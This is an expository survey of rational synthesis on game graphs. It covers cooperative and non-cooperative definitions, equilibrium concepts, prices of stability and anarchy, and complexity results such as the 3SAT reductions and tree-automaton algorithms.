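φ₀ = G (¬u₁ → X ¬d₂) ∧ G (¬u₂ → X ¬d₁) ∧ G F u₁ ∧ G F u₂

φ₁ = G F d₁

φ₂ = G F d₂

The first two parts of φ₀ state the rule that an agent may download only if the other agent uploaded at the previous step. The other two parts require both agents to upload infinitely often. Ordinary synthesis fails here for the same reason as with the two file-sharers. The cooperative problem has a solution in which the server allows every download the rule permits, the designer suggests that both agents play tit for tat, and all three players win.

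Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution. They keep the same server program and suppose that neither agent ever uploads. Nobody can download, and an agent that started uploading would only help the other. These strategies therefore form a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium in which φ₀ is false.

That argument defeats one program, but the problem asks whether any program works. Kupferman and colleagues do not consider a server that behaves as follows:

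- As long as the two agents have made the same choice at every step, it allows both downloads right after a step at which both uploaded, and none otherwise.
- Once one agent uploads alone, it allows that agent's downloads at every later step and never allows the other's again.

This program solves the non-cooperative problem:

1. An agent that always uploads wins, whatever the other does. If the other agent always uploads too, both can download at every step after the first. If the other agent ever fails to upload, the first agent has uploaded alone and can download forever.
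2. Both agents therefore win in every 0-fixed Nash equilibrium, since a losing agent could switch to always uploading.
3. If either agent ever uploaded alone, the other would lose. So in an equilibrium the agents make the same choice at every step.
4. Both agents download infinitely often, and while their choices match, downloads follow only joint uploads. There are therefore infinitely many joint uploads and no download breaks the rule, so φ₀ holds.

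Equilibria also exist; in one, both agents always upload. The same program works for dominant strategies and subgame-perfect equilibrium. So the example, as Kupferman and colleagues state it, has a solution.

The program relies on a threat to break the download rule. After an agent uploads alone, the server would let it download even if the other agent never uploaded. But φ₀ has to hold only in equilibrium, where the server never carries out the threat.

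The original conclusion is correct if the download rule is instead a fixed law of the game, for example because files pass directly from one agent to the other, so the server cannot provide a file that nobody uploaded. Every server program then fails, because both agents can again choose never to upload. Neither can download, and neither can change this by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium in which φ₀ is false.

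The original input has no game graph, so such a law has to be written as a formula. Putting it in φ₀ makes it one of the system's aims, which the system may give up outside equilibrium. To make the law binding, the designer can either put it in the extra formula φ₀′ that Fisman and colleagues proposed, which must hold on every run, or build it into the edges of a game graph.

### The best equilibrium and the worst

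Game theorists had already studied how much depends on which equilibrium the players reach. They give each profile a utility, which measures how well the players do as a whole, and compare the best possible utility with what equilibria achieve:

price of stability = (utility of the best profile) / (utility of the best equilibrium)

price of anarchy = (utility of the best profile) / (utility of the worst equilibrium)

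Kupferman's lecture slides on rational synthesis illustrate these measures with players who share the cost of network channels. (For costs, the fractions are inverted.) Suppose k players need to send messages from s to t, and each can use a channel that costs k or one that costs 1 + ε, for some small ε. If they all use the expensive channel, each pays 1. A player who switched alone would pay 1 + ε, so this is an equilibrium, although the total cost is about k times the minimum. It is also an equilibrium for all of them to use the cheap channel.

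Even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum. Suppose four players can share a route that costs 1 + ε, or each take a private route, with the private routes costing 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Sharing is cheapest overall, but the player with the cheapest private route would save ε/4 by leaving. The other three would then each pay more, so the player with the next cheapest private route would leave too. Eventually all four use private routes, at a total cost of 25/12.

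Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli, in *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games*, connect the cooperative problem with the price of stability, because the designer can suggest the best equilibrium. They connect the non-cooperative problem with the price of anarchy, because the agents may play the worst one. If the system's payoff is a number, the designer can obtain

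cooperative: the maximum over π₀ of the system's payoff in the best 0-fixed equilibrium

non-cooperative: the maximum over π₀ of the system's payoff in the worst 0-fixed equilibrium

Almagor and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, each of k agents sets one signal, x₁ to xₖ. Each of the first k − 1 agents wants its own signal on and xₖ off. Agent k wants either xₖ on or all the other signals on. If xₖ is off and all the others are on, everyone wins. If xₖ is on and all the others are off, only agent k wins, but this is also an equilibrium because no other agent can win by changing only its own signal. The utility function gives agent k's success the weight ε and divides the remaining 1 − ε equally among the other agents. The best equilibrium has utility 1, and the worst has utility ε.

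The weights account for much of this gap. If every agent had equal weight, the same game would give a ratio of k, which still grows with the number of agents. That ratio would apply to a system whose payoff is the number of satisfied agents. Almagor and colleagues say their result settles a discussion about whether both definitions are necessary. It does show that neither definition can replace the other, but a designer can't use it to predict which equilibrium a particular group of agents will reach.

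They also define versions of the two prices for games in which the designer controls some of the players. One version fixes the controlled players' strategies first, then compares the best profile with the equilibria that remain possible, and takes the smallest ratio over all choices of those strategies. A low ratio can be misleading because it measures how much the agents' selfishness reduces utility once the program is in place, not the damage done by the program itself. For example, if a program makes every outcome equally bad but with positive utility, the ratio is 1.

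### Success when no equilibrium exists

"Every equilibrium satisfies φ₀" is true if there are no equilibria. When one agent wants their signals to match at step 0 and the other wants them to differ, no equilibrium exists, so every program solves the non-cooperative problem, even if φ₀ is the formula "false".

A synthesis algorithm could even create this situation on purpose. Suppose the system controls a signal c, agent 1 controls p and r, and agent 2 controls q. The objectives are

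φ₀ = F r

φ₁ = ¬c ∨ (p ↔ q)

φ₂ = ¬c ∨ ¬(p ↔ q)

If the system leaves c off at step 0, both agents win whatever they do. Every profile is then an equilibrium, including those in which agent 1 never turns on r, so the program fails. If the system turns c on at step 0, the agents are in the matching game, which has no equilibrium. This program therefore satisfies the definition, even though agent 1 has no reason to turn on r. Brice calls this kind of limitation "the temptation of chaos". For games where rational responses may not exist, Brice proposes instead that the specification should hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

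Kupferman and Shenwald repair the definition by also requiring that an equilibrium exist:

∃y₀ [ ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ Sol(y) ∧ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ( Sol(y) → φ₀(y) ) ]

The addition matters in the original setting, where all players set their signals simultaneously, but not for Nash equilibrium in turn-based games with the objectives defined earlier. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) states the non-cooperative problem without the addition.

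### Coalitions and unexpected behaviour

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single agent. In the file-sharing network with a fixed download rule, the agents are stuck in the bad equilibrium only because neither benefits from starting to upload alone. If they could talk to each other, they would both start.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines two kinds of stability that account for groups of players. Let uᵢ(π) be player i's payoff in the profile π, and let π[τ_C] be the profile obtained from π when the members of a group C switch to the strategies τ_C.

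- π is k-resilient if uᵢ(π[τ_C]) ≤ uᵢ(π) for every group C of at most k players, every τ_C and every i in C. No member of a deviating group gains.
- π is t-immune if uᵢ(π[τ_T]) ≥ uᵢ(π) for every group T of at most t players, every τ_T and every i outside T. No player outside the deviating group loses by the deviation.

A Nash equilibrium is the same as a 1-resilient profile. Kupferman and colleagues use both notions as solution concepts for rational synthesis. The system follows π₀ while groups of agents deviate.

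Halpern (2008) gives a short example for each in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. In the first, every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, all get nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 2-resilient, because any two players can get 2 each by switching to 1 together. In the second example, players sit at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient to groups of every size, because players who leave get 1 instead of 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because one irrational player who leaves reduces the others' payoff from 2 to 0.

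Because no member may gain, a deviation counts against a profile even if it helps only one member and hurts the others. Abraham and colleagues defend this strict requirement with the example of a player who hijacks other machines in a network, or who threatens or pays the other members to go along. They base their case for immunity on the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 percent of users shared no files, while the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Those hosts evidently wanted something other than what a designer would have assumed.

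Requiring resilience leaves fewer equilibria. This makes the cooperative problem harder, because the designer has fewer equilibria to suggest, and the non-cooperative problem easier, because the designer has fewer to guard against. For example, suppose the file server with the fixed download rule allows every download that the rule permits. Two agents who always upload both win, so both must win in every 2-resilient profile. Both then download infinitely often, which requires both to upload infinitely often. The non-cooperative problem therefore has a solution under 2-resilience, although it had none under Nash equilibrium. However, 2-resilient profiles exist less often than Nash equilibria, so the danger of empty success is greater.

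Immunity makes less sense as a way to predict what agents will do. When payoffs are win-or-lose, a profile in which everyone loses is t-immune for every t, because nobody can do worse. Immunity is more useful as an extra requirement on a profile the designer suggests, to protect the agents who follow the profile from those who deviate.

Profiles of dominant strategies are not the same as profiles that are immune to deviations by all the other players, although Kupferman and colleagues claim that they are. Neither property implies the other. An agent that loses needlessly can be part of an immune profile, although its strategy is not dominant. If agent 1 wins exactly when agent 2 turns on q, then every strategy of agent 1 is dominant, but agent 2 can still make it lose. Abraham and colleagues formally define a profile as (k, t)-robust if no member of a group of up to k players can gain by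 deviating, even while up to t other players do whatever they like. With n agents, a profile consists of dominant strategies if and only if it is (1, n − 1)-robust under this definition.

*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) extends resilience and immunity to concurrent games on graphs. It tests a profile by treating the profile as one player's strategy in a two-player game where the other player chooses the deviations. It also relaxes immunity by letting deviations lower the other players' payoffs by up to a fixed amount r.

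The system may consist of several components with different objectives. Kupferman and colleagues therefore define coalition-against-coalition synthesis, with one solution concept for the system's components and another for the agents. In the cooperative version, the designer looks for a profile in which each group is in equilibrium when the other group's strategies are fixed. In the non-cooperative version, the designer fixes only the components' strategies, and the components must be in equilibrium whenever the agents are.

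Neither version requires the components to achieve their objectives. Suppose the system has one component, whose objective is F p, and an agent who controls p never makes p true. The component fails, but it could not do better, so the profile can still count as a solution under Nash equilibrium. This makes the definition weaker than the original even for a system with a single component. A designer who wants the objectives to hold has to add them as a separate condition.

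Kupferman and colleagues' example is a cash machine with two components. One pays out money, and the other raises an alarm if the customers' requests overlap, which stops all payments forever. Each customer wants infinitely many withdrawals. The example illustrates the definition but not the benefit of rational agents, because the two components can achieve their objectives whatever the customers do, provided that the payment rule doesn't force a customer to come back after a withdrawal. In one equilibrium, both customers make requests at every step, so the machine shuts down and neither gets infinitely many withdrawals.

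### Which definition fits a real system?

The cooperative definition fits when the system can send suggestions to the agents and the agents are willing to follow them, which Kupferman and Shenwald treat as separate conditions. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) likewise assigns the cooperative problem to systems that can suggest a whole profile. Halpern adds that agents may comply because finding a better strategy may take more effort than it is worth. A vendor who supplies the default software for every machine in a network can rely on that reluctance to some extent.

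The non-cooperative definition fits a server whose clients are written by independent programmers with known goals. The designer cannot choose which equilibrium the clients play, so the server has to work even in the worst one. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) applies the same requirement to agents who ignore empty threats.

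However, the non-cooperative definition assumes that the agents reach some equilibrium together, which is doubtful if they cannot communicate. Halpern asks why players in a game with several equilibria should reach any of them if they play only once, since no player knows which one the others have in mind. In the channel game, suppose the system wins if the two agents choose the same channel infinitely often. Each agent can always match the other's fixed strategy, so both agents win in every Nash equilibrium, and any program solves the non-cooperative problem. But without a published suggestion, one agent may always pick A while the other always picks B, and then the system loses. The definition does not cover this outcome because the two strategies do not form an equilibrium together, even though each is part of one.

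The definition is therefore more convincing when agents can adjust to one another before they settle on strategies. Even then, Kupferman and Shenwald caution, agents who keep switching to their best responses may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists.

Many systems have agents of both kinds. Kupferman and Shenwald generalise the two problems by letting the designer make suggestions to some agents, the cooperative ones, but not to the others. If y_A stands for the strategies of the cooperative agents and y_B for those of the rest, the problem becomes

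∃y₀ ∃y_A [ ∃y_B Sol(y) ∧ ∀y_B ( Sol(y) → φ₀(y) ) ]

In the example with p and q, suppose the designer can make suggestions to agent 1 but not to agent 2. The system still cannot guarantee φ₀, because agent 2 may choose s over r. If the objective were only F p ∧ F t, a suggestion to agent 1 would be enough. The same framework can include a hostile agent, such as a network attacker, whose objective is ¬φ₀.

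## Cooperative rational synthesis on game graphs (2008–2016)

Translating LTL into automata takes doubly exponential time, which hides any difficulty the agents add to synthesis. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016) avoided the translation in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* by taking as input a turn-based game graph marked with one of the eight classes of objective. A two-player safety game on this kind of graph takes linear time to solve, so if the problem becomes NP-complete with more players, the extra players must be the reason.

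Much of the answer was already in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, where Ummels (2008) studied equilibria on the same kind of graph a year before Fisman and colleagues defined rational synthesis. An existing algorithm could compute a Nash equilibrium, but it could return one in which every player loses even when there was another in which every player wins. Ummels therefore let the user set lower and upper bounds on each player's payoff and asked whether any Nash equilibrium falls within them.

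Cooperative rational synthesis is the case where the system must get 1 and each agent may get 0 or 1. A 0-fixed equilibrium in which the system wins is also a Nash equilibrium of the full game. A designer who wants certain agents to win as well can raise their lower bounds to 1.

### Which plays can be equilibrium outcomes?

Let Wᵢ be agent i's winning region, the set of vertices from which agent i can secure its objective whatever the other players, including the system, do. An objective is *tail* if changing a finite prefix of a play never affects whether the play satisfies it. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller objectives are all tail.

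**Characterisation.** When the agents have reachability or tail objectives, a play π is the outcome of a 0-fixed equilibrium if and only if π never visits Wᵢ for any agent i that loses on π.

If φᵢ expresses agent i's objective in LTL, with the vertices as signals, the condition is the conjunction over all agents of

¬φᵢ → G ¬Wᵢ

Ummels proved this for tail objectives, and Condurache and colleagues extended it to reachability. They illustrate it with a three-vertex graph. The agent owns vertex 1 and can stay there or move to 2. The system owns vertex 2 and can stay there or move to 3, where the play remains forever. The system wants to reach 2, and the agent wants to reach 3.

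The agent's winning region is {3}, because the system can stay at 2 forever. The play 1, 2, 3, 3, … is an equilibrium outcome in which both win. The play 1, 2, 2, 2, … is also an equilibrium outcome, because the agent loses but the play never visits 3. So a program that stays at 2 forever is a solution, like the file-sharing program that never uploads. An agent with an empty winning region places no restriction on the designer.

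**Every equilibrium outcome meets the condition.** Suppose π is the outcome of a 0-fixed equilibrium, agent i loses on π, and π visits a vertex v in Wᵢ. Agent i could follow its strategy until v and then switch to one that wins from v whatever the other players do. The moves before v can't prevent this win, because a tail objective doesn't depend on them and a reachability objective is met by a visit to the target at any time. Agent i would therefore gain by deviating, which contradicts the equilibrium.

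**Every play that meets the condition is an equilibrium outcome.** The proof constructs the equilibrium from π:

1. All players follow π as long as nobody leaves it.
2. Suppose agent j leaves π at a vertex v. Everybody can see who did it, because only the owner of v moves there.
3. From then on, all the other players, including the system, follow a *punishing strategy*, a joint strategy that makes j lose if possible.

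An agent that wins on π gains nothing by leaving. If j loses on π, then v lies outside Wⱼ. The game between j and the coalition of the other agents is zero-sum and determined, so from v the coalition has a strategy that defeats j, whatever edge j takes. With a tail objective, j then loses the whole play. With a reachability objective, j also loses the whole play, because it had not reached its target before v (otherwise it would win on π). So no agent gains by leaving, and π is the outcome of a 0-fixed equilibrium.

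Ummels points out that economists use the same device in the theory of repeated games, where it is called a threat strategy or trigger strategy. The punishers may have to give up their own objectives to punish. Nash equilibrium permits this, but subgame-perfect equilibrium does not and needs another characterisation.

The argument also shows that randomisation doesn't help here. In a randomised equilibrium, the play almost surely meets the condition for every agent. If the system also wins with probability 1, then some play meets the condition for every agent and is winning for the system, and punishing strategies turn that play into an equilibrium without randomness.

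### The exception for safety

The condition is too strict for safety objectives. Suppose a graph has a single path a, b, c, c, c, … and an agent must avoid b. The agent loses, but the path is an equilibrium outcome because nobody has a choice. The condition would still reject the path because it reaches c after the agent has lost, and c is in the agent's winning region, since a play starting there would be safe forever.

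For safety objectives, where Sᵢ is agent i's set of safe vertices, Condurache and colleagues use

G Sᵢ ∨ (¬Wᵢ U ¬Sᵢ)

Either the play never reaches a vertex that is unsafe for agent i, or it reaches one without first visiting Wᵢ. The proof is the same, except that it considers only deviations before the first unsafe vertex. After that vertex, agent i has already lost and cannot gain by deviating, so nobody needs to punish it.

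### The algorithm

The characterisation replaces a search over strategy profiles with a search for one path:

1. For each agent i, compute Wᵢ by solving the two-player game between i and everybody else.
2. Look for a path from the starting vertex that satisfies φ₀ and the condition for every agent.

If such a path exists, then so does one that is a lasso, which is a finite prefix x followed by a cycle y repeated forever, written xy^ω. In this lasso, x and y together have length polynomial in the number n of vertices. For tail objectives, only the set U of vertices that the path visits infinitely often and the vertices it passes on the way to U matter. A path to U needs at most n steps, and a cycle through all of U needs at most n² steps. For reachability and safety, the order in which the path first visits each vertex also matters, but there are at most n first visits, and the path needs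 at most n steps between consecutive ones.

A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a lasso, identify the agents that lose on it and check that it avoids their winning regions. For reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, computing the winning regions takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. The lasso and the punishing strategies together define the system's program and the suggestions to the agents. Ummels shows that for Streett objectives, and hence for Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives, a finite-state machine with O(n²) states can implement the whole strategy profile.

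### Why safety is NP-hard

Condurache and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for safety by a reduction from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Their construction uses one agent per clause. Take the formula

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)

The system chooses a value for x by moving to the vertex "x = 0" or "x = 1", then does the same for y and z. The play then reaches C₁, where agent 1 can continue to C₂ or leave for a vertex called *exit*. Agent 2 has the same choice at C₂, and agent 3 at C₃, where continuing leads to a vertex called *end*. The only edge out of *exit* or *end* is a loop back to the same vertex. The graph has 14 vertices.

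The system must avoid *exit*. Every agent must avoid *end*, and also every vertex that makes its own clause true:

| Agent | Clause | Unsafe vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y ∨ z | x = 1, y = 1, z = 1, *end* |
| 2 | ¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z | x = 0, y = 1, z = 0, *end* |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z | x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, *end* |

Suppose the system sets all three variables to 1, which satisfies the formula. Agent 1 loses at "x = 1", agent 2 at "y = 1" and agent 3 at "z = 1". They have already lost by the time they can choose, so none gains by leaving. The designer can suggest that they all continue to *end*, and the system wins.

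Suppose the system sets x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, which makes the second clause false. Agent 2 reaches C₂ without having visited an unsafe vertex. It will lose at *end* if it continues, but it can stay safe forever by leaving for *exit*, so the play to *end* is not an equilibrium outcome.

The same reasoning works for every formula. The system wins only if the play reaches *end*. In an equilibrium, that happens only if every agent has already lost, which means that every clause is true. So the designer has a solution if and only if the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with m variables and k clauses, the graph has 3m + k + 2 vertices, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

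With slightly different objectives, the same graph proves NP-hardness for reachability. The system wants to reach *end*, and each agent wants to reach *exit* or a vertex that makes its clause true. Agents whose clauses are true have already won and can continue, while an agent whose clause is false would leave for *exit*.

### Results by objective

Condurache and colleagues combined Ummels's bounds with their own. In the table, P^NP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets immediate answers to questions in NP. UP is the part of NP where every "yes" instance has exactly one valid certificate.

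| Objective | Any number of agents | Fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | NP-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Reachability | NP-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Büchi | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | in UP ∩ coUP, at least as hard as two-player parity games |
| Streett | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rabin | in P^NP, NP-hard and coNP-hard | in P^NP, coNP-hard |
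| Muller (as a Boolean formula) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The same paper also studies the non-cooperative problem, which is harder for most of these objectives. In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) still give the same bounds for the cooperative problem with any number of agents for reachability, safety and co-Büchi, and polynomial time for Büchi. They also show that an algorithm can construct *some* equilibrium in polynomial time for these four objectives, although the players may have to randomise. The NP-hardness therefore comes from requiring the system to win.

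### Why Büchi is easier than co-Büchi

For both objectives, the result depends only on the set U of vertices that the play visits infinitely often, which must be strongly connected (every vertex in U can reach every other without leaving U). With Büchi objectives, enlarging U can only help. More agents then visit their target sets infinitely often, so fewer agents lose and the play has fewer winning regions to avoid. Ummels's algorithm therefore starts with the largest candidates:

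1. Split the graph into its maximal strongly connected components. Discard any component that contains none of the system's target vertices.
2. For each remaining component C, list the agents with no target vertex in C. They would lose in C and in every subset of C.
3. Remove those agents' winning regions from C. If this removes something, go back to step 1 with what is left of C.
4. If it removes nothing, check whether a path from the start reaches C while avoiding the same regions. If so, cycling through all of C solves the problem. If not, discard C.

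Every removal is forced, so the algorithm never has to guess or backtrack. It examines at most as many subgraphs as there are vertices.

With co-Büchi objectives, an agent wants to visit its set F only finitely often, so shrinking U helps. But there may be no single smallest U. If two strongly connected sets overlap, their union is strongly connected, but their intersection may not be, and a graph can have exponentially many minimal cycles.

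Ummels uses this difficulty to prove NP-hardness, with one agent per *variable*. The system cycles through the clauses of a formula, choosing one literal from each. Choosing X or ¬X leads to a vertex controlled by agent X. At ¬X, the agent can continue to the next clause or move to a sink, where the play stays forever. The system must avoid the sink. Agent X loses if the play visits vertices for the literal X infinitely often.

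Suppose the system keeps choosing X in one clause and ¬X in another. Agent X is losing, so at ¬X it escapes to the sink and wins. To prevent this, a system that chooses X infinitely often must never choose ¬X, so the literals it keeps choosing form a satisfying assignment. Conversely, if the system always chooses literals that a satisfying assignment makes true, each agent either wins already or never gets a chance to escape.

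Both reductions need many agents, which explains why the problem becomes easy when their number is fixed. For co-Büchi and parity objectives, Ummels shows more precisely that the difficulty depends on the number of agents whose result the designer leaves open. If the designer specifies who wins and who loses, finding an equilibrium with co-Büchi objectives takes polynomial time, even with many agents. Specifying the results doesn't remove the difficulty for safety objectives, because every agent loses in every solution of the 3SAT game, and knowing this doesn't help the designer find the path.

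### Streett and Rabin

In the Streett row, the multiplayer problem is in NP even though deciding whether a player with a Streett objective can win a two-player game is coNP-complete. This is because an equilibrium needs evidence that a losing agent *cannot* win. The punishers' objective is the complement of a Streett objective, which is a Rabin objective, and memoryless strategies are enough for Rabin objectives.

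An algorithm can therefore guess a memoryless punishing strategy for each losing agent and a set Zᵢ of vertices that the play will avoid. It then checks that the punishment works from every vertex outside Zᵢ. This check takes polynomial time because only one player still has choices once the punishers' moves are fixed. The algorithm never has to compute Wᵢ exactly, since a successful check guarantees that Zᵢ contains Wᵢ.

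If the agents have Rabin objectives, a short certificate can show that an agent wins, but unless NP equals coNP, there isn't always a short certificate that an agent can't win. The P^NP algorithm instead uses an NP oracle to check, for each agent and vertex, whether the vertex is in the agent's winning region, and then whether a suitable lasso exists. Ummels remarks that a logarithmic number of oracle queries is enough.

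### Carrying over lower bounds from two-player games

Condurache and colleagues show that even with one agent, cooperative synthesis is at least as hard as the complement of the corresponding two-player game. Let G be a zero-sum game between players A and B, in which A has the objective ψ. Add a new starting vertex v with two edges, one to the start of G and one to a new vertex w that has only a loop. Then assign the players:

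- The agent owns v and all of A's vertices. Its objective is ψ, and it loses if the play goes to w.
- The system owns B's vertices. It wins only if the play goes to w.

The system can win only on the play v, w, w, …, where the agent loses. By the characterisation, this play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when v is outside the agent's winning region, that is, when A cannot win G. In that case, the system threatens to play B's winning strategy if the agent enters G. So the cooperative problem has a solution if and only if A has no winning strategy in G.

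The reduction swaps "yes" and "no" answers, so the coNP-hardness of Streett games becomes NP-hardness, and the NP-hardness of Rabin games becomes coNP-hardness. PTIME and PSPACE are closed under complement, so hardness for those classes carries over unchanged.

The Muller row follows from this reduction. The two-player game is already PSPACE-complete when the objective is written as a Boolean formula over the vertices. The problem stays in PSPACE with more agents, since polynomial space is enough to compute all the winning regions and then search for a lasso.

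This result also depends on the notation. If every player's winning sets are listed in full, an algorithm can try each set U on the system's list. It finds the agents that lose if the play visits exactly U infinitely often, removes their winning regions, and checks whether U is strongly connected and still reachable. Computing the winning regions takes polynomial time in this notation, so the whole algorithm does too.

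### When the deviator is unknown

To punish a deviation, players must know who deviated. If all players move simultaneously and see only the resulting vertex, any of several players may have caused an unexpected step. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, handle this with a two-player game called the suspect game. At each step, one player, Eve, proposes a move for everybody. Her opponent, Adam, either accepts the proposal or changes one player's move. The position records the *suspects*, the players who could have caused all the deviations so far by acting alone. Eve must ensure that no remaining suspect turns a loss into a win.

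The suspect game is only polynomially larger than the input, even though it records sets of suspects. Each suspect must have had at least two available moves, so with k suspects the input's transition table already has at least 2^k entries.

For reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, the complexity is the same as in turn-based games. Parity objectives become harder. The problem is NP-complete in turn-based games, but Bouyer and colleagues show that here it is complete for the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a single batch of NP queries.

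## Non-cooperative rational synthesis on game graphs (2016–2018)

The cooperative algorithm needs to find only one path through the graph, an equilibrium outcome in which the system wins. In the non-cooperative problem, the agents pick the equilibrium, so the designer needs a strategy for the system that makes it win in every equilibrium. Condurache and colleagues also solved this problem in their 2016 paper, but with quite different methods.

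### A shortcut that fails

The winning-region characterisation suggests a simple approach. Let Eq be the condition that a play never enters the winning region of an agent that loses on it. The system could play a two-player game against all the agents together, with the objective

Eq → φ₀

If the system wins this game, its strategy solves the non-cooperative problem, because the outcome of every 0-fixed equilibrium meets Eq. But the system can lose even when a solution exists. This happens on the three-vertex graph from the cooperative problem, where the agent decides whether to move from 1 to 2 and wants to reach 3, and the system decides whether to move from 2 to 3 and wants to reach 2.

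The agent's winning region is {3}, and the agent loses exactly on the plays that avoid 3. Every play therefore meets Eq, so the system's objective in the two-player game reduces to F 2. The agent prevents this by staying at 1 forever.

Yet always moving from 2 to 3 solves the non-cooperative problem. Against this program the agent can win by moving to 2, so staying at 1 forever is not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium the agent moves to 2 at some point, and both players win. The program that stays at 2 forever solves only the cooperative problem. The agent loses against it whatever it does, so staying at 1 is also an equilibrium.

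The shortcut fails because it computes the winning regions as if the system could still make any move. Once the designer has fixed a program that moves to vertex 3, the agent can win from all three vertices. So the winning regions depend on the program, which the algorithm has not found yet. A program with memory may also behave differently on two visits to the same vertex, so whether an agent can win depends on the whole history.

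### Good deviation points

Let π₀ be a system strategy and ρ a play consistent with it, meaning that every system move in ρ is the one π₀ prescribes. A history h along ρ is a *good deviation point* for agent i if

- agent i loses on ρ, and
- from h onwards, agent i has a strategy that wins against all strategies of the other agents, as long as the system keeps to π₀.

**Lemma.** A system strategy π₀ solves the non-cooperative problem if and only if every play consistent with π₀ either satisfies φ₀ or has a good deviation point for some agent.

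To prove this, it is enough to show that a play has no good deviation point exactly when it is the outcome of a 0-fixed equilibrium containing π₀.

Suppose first that ρ has a good deviation point h for agent i. In any profile that produces ρ, agent i can gain by following its strategy up to h and then switching to the winning one, so no such profile is an equilibrium.

Now suppose that ρ has no good deviation point. As in the cooperative problem, the agents follow ρ and punish anyone who leaves it, but here the system keeps running its program and doesn't help punish. If agent j loses on ρ and leaves it at a history h, then j has no winning strategy from h, because otherwise h would be a good deviation point. The game between j and the other agents is turn-based and zero-sum, so by determinacy the other agents can defeat j from h. Hence ρ is an equilibrium outcome.

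### A tree automaton for the solutions

Condurache and colleagues write the system's strategy as a tree whose nodes are histories, each with a label. If a history ends at a system vertex, its label is the next vertex the strategy picks. If it ends at a vertex of agent i, the label only records that it is agent i's turn. The algorithm builds a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the trees that satisfy the lemma's condition.

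Besides the current vertex, each state of the automaton contains two sets of agents:

- **W** contains the agents that are now carrying out a winning deviation. From here on, they must win.
- **D** contains the agents that passed up a winning deviation earlier on this branch.

Both sets are empty at the root. At a system vertex, the automaton follows the label and keeps the sets as they are. At a vertex of agent i, its options depend on where i is:

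- **In neither set:** The automaton can pass both sets on unchanged to all successors. Or it can guess that agent i has a winning deviation here. It then picks the successor that i should move to and adds i to W on that branch. On the branches through the other successors, it adds i to D.
- **In W:** The automaton picks the successor that agent i's winning strategy moves to and keeps i in W there. On the other branches, it moves i from W to D.
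- **In D:** The automaton passes both sets on unchanged.

When another agent moves, agent i's membership in the sets stays the same on every branch, so the automaton tests i's strategy against everything the other agents might do.

Each agent can enter W once and D once, and it never leaves D. With k agents, the pair (W, D) therefore changes at most 2k times along a branch, so both sets eventually stop changing. The automaton accepts a branch if, for the final sets,

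(every agent in W wins) and (the system wins or some agent in D loses).

The first part checks that the guessed deviations win. The second part is the lemma's condition, since an agent in D that loses has a good deviation point on the branch. One deviation per agent is enough, so the automaton never has to guess again for an agent in D.

Suppose the program on the three-vertex graph moves from 2 to 3. At vertex 1, the automaton guesses that the agent can win by moving to 2, and all the branches pass. On the branch 1, 2, 3, 3, …, the agent is in W and both players win. On the branch 1, 1, 1, …, the agent is in D and loses. If the agent stays at 1 for a while and then moves to 2, the system wins.

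No guess works for the program that stays at 2 forever. If the automaton guesses a deviation at some visit to vertex 1, it must accept a branch on which the agent moves to 2, stays there forever and loses while in W. If it never guesses a deviation, the system loses on the branch 1, 1, 1, … and D is empty.

A designer can also intersect this automaton with another one to add a rule that the program must never break.

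### Building and attacking a tree

A solution exists if and only if the automaton accepts some tree. As in ordinary synthesis, the emptiness test is a two-player game in which Eve builds a tree and a run of the automaton on it, and Adam picks a branch. At a system vertex, Eve picks the system's move. At an agent's vertex, Eve decides whether to guess a deviation and, if so, which successor it leads to. Adam then picks the successor where the play continues. Eve wins if the automaton accepts the resulting branch. A winning strategy for Eve contains a program for the system.

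Each agent is in W, in D or in neither, so a game with k agents and n vertices has about 3^k · n positions. This number is exponential in k, but a single play visits few of the positions, which is enough to solve the game in polynomial space for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives.

For reachability, Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, add a third set P, the players that have already reached their targets. P only grows, so it too eventually stops changing. Eve wins if, from some point on, every agent in W is in P, and either the system is in P or some agent in D is outside P.

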